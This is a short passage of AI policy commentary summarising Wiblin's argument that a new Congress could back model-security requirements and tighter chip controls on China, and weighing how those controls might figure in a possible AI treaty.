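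Congress may change what Washington requires. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. Wiblin expects both parties to support measures such as forcing companies to secure their models against theft before they train stronger ones, which would be a domestic rule on development practices. He also expects both to support tighter chip controls on China, which he thinks would strengthen the American position if the United States ever sought an AI treaty. The controls would help only if American negotiators were prepared to lift them in return for something China could do without giving up the race.
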